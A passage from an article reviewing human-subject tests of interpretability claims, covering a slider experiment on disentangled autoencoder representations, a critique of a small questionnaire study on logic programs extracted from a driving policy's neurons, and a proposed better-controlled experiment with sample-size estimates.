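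Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable or made similar claims. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Turning the dials of a representation

Explanation length links separateness to understanding only indirectly. Ross and colleagues tested the connection directly, using networks that generate pictures from a code of five numbers. Each number had a slider on the screen. Participants saw a starting picture and a target, and had to move the sliders until the first picture matched the target by at least 90 per cent. They could skip a question after 30 seconds.

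The experiment used two artificial data sets. One showed simple shapes that varied in type, size, rotation and position, and the other showed lines combined with waves. For each data set, 15 people worked with three models. In the first, the sliders controlled the true factors. The second was a variational autoencoder, whose training tends to separate factors partially, and the third was a plain autoencoder, which tends to mix them. The table gives the average share of pictures that people matched.

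| Model | Shapes | Lines and waves |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 83% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

The order agrees with the disentanglement scores, which included MIG, and so do the participants' comments. One person using the true factors worked out on the first question what every slider did. With the variational autoencoder, the same person noticed that two sliders moved the object diagonally, which was confusing because each changed horizontal and vertical position together.

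This experiment is the most direct evidence that people find separated factors easier to work with. It concerns finding and changing the right part of a model, which an engineer has to do to repair a policy. However, it covers only three models per data set, and Ross and colleagues chose two of them to be as different as possible, so it does not establish that people would notice the smaller differences between most of the robot networks. The MIG in this experiment also used the true factors and had no calibration, unlike the version Wang and colleagues use for robots.

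Ross and colleagues also tried an easier test, in which people saw a picture and guessed whether one hidden slider was low, medium or high, using example pictures of each. On the lines and waves, people guessed correctly 81 per cent of the time with the plain autoencoder and 65 per cent with the true factors. The plain autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike that people could match them by eye without understanding the slider. The true factors included the phase of the wave, for which "low" and "high" look nearly identical because the phase returns to its starting point after a full cycle. A badly chosen test can therefore give the less understandable model a higher score.

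On photographs of handwritten digits, where nobody knows the true factors, the slider task also distinguished between methods that researchers had assumed to be more or less interpretable. The results excluded people who matched none of seven digits. This left only 42 per cent of participants for the hardest model and 88 per cent for the easiest, which probably made the hard models look better than they were.

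### Ten people and a steering wheel

In the study by Wang and colleagues, each question showed the image from the car's front camera and the logic programs inferred from the neurons. Participants chose between the policy's actual steering angle and a random angle in the opposite direction, so the question was essentially whether the car would steer left or right. They could also answer that they did not know, and tick a box if the logic program was not helping.

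The questionnaire had 144 questions and took about 20 minutes, or roughly eight seconds per question. Wang and colleagues report that 62 questions came from the NCP and 62 from the other designs, a total of 124. They do not explain the remaining 20.

| Source of the questions | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.648 ± 0.065 | 0.971 ± 0.078 |
| Other designs | 0.603 ± 0.053 | 0.814 ± 0.021 |

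Wang and colleagues conclude that the logic programs are useful because participants scored above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two angles. These accuracies don't establish that, because the participants also saw the road, and anyone looking at a left-hand bend can guess that the car will steer left. No group saw only the images, so the experiment cannot show whether the logic programs improved the answers or made them worse.

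The NCP's advantage of 0.045 corresponds to about three more correct answers out of 62. If the two accuracies are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.027, so chance could easily explain it. Even a real difference could have come from how well the policy drove instead of from the explanations. The NCP drove far better than the ODE-RNN, one of the other designs. Someone who ignores the logic program and picks the sensible direction will be right more often about a policy that steers sensibly.

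The satisfaction score is the share of questions on which people did *not* tick the box, so someone who never noticed it would count as fully satisfied. The gap between 0.971 and 0.814 is large compared with the differences between people, so participants probably found the NCP's programs less of a hindrance. But an explanation can seem helpful without being correct, and in driving, about four in ten of the conditions inferred from the NCP's neurons were false. The questionnaire also recorded response times, the measure most affected by explanation length in the experiment by Lage and colleagues, but the published results do not include them.

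Wang and colleagues describe the study as a minimal experiment that adds to the work of Lage and colleagues, and call for more rigorous research with people. *ReShap* (2026), a later study with more participants, does not settle the question either. It asked 50 people to infer which action a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree is itself the policy, so anyone who follows its branches correctly will get the right answer. The study also used only one tree, so it can't show whether people understand one kind of policy better than another.

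### A test that would isolate the explanations

A better test would compare policies that drive identically but have different neurons. An experimenter could make these from a single trained network by rotating the neurons' responses in one added layer and rotating them back in the next. The questions and correct answers would then be the same for every version. The experimenter could try many rotations and choose versions that cover a wide range of MIG scores.

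The experiment would have three groups. One would see only the camera image. Another would see the image with the correct logic program, and different people in this group would get programs from different versions of the network. The last would see the image with a logic program from a different moment of the drive, to check whether any official-looking text changes people's answers. If the explanations help, people with the correct programs should do better than both other groups. If MIG tracks understanding, their accuracy should also rise with the MIG of the version they were given. The experimenter could calculate the other scores for the same versions, including scores against a fixed list of factors, and compare how well each predicts people's accuracy.

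The questions should include moments when the policy is about to make a mistake, because a person can predict good driving without any explanation. They should also cover more than left or right, such as how sharply the car will turn. To test whether participants can repair the policy, researchers could give them a slider for each neuron, as in the picture experiment, and ask them to make the car brake more gently without changing its steering. A simulator would show whether they had succeeded.

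The required sample sizes are moderate. If people vary as much as the ten participants did and each answers about 60 questions, around 30 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 4.5 percentage points between two groups. Testing whether a score predicts accuracy would also require about 30 versions of the network if the true correlation is 0.5, which is five times the number of networks used for the driving correlations. Repeating the test with several trained networks would also be useful, since a result from rotations of a single network might depend on how that network drives.
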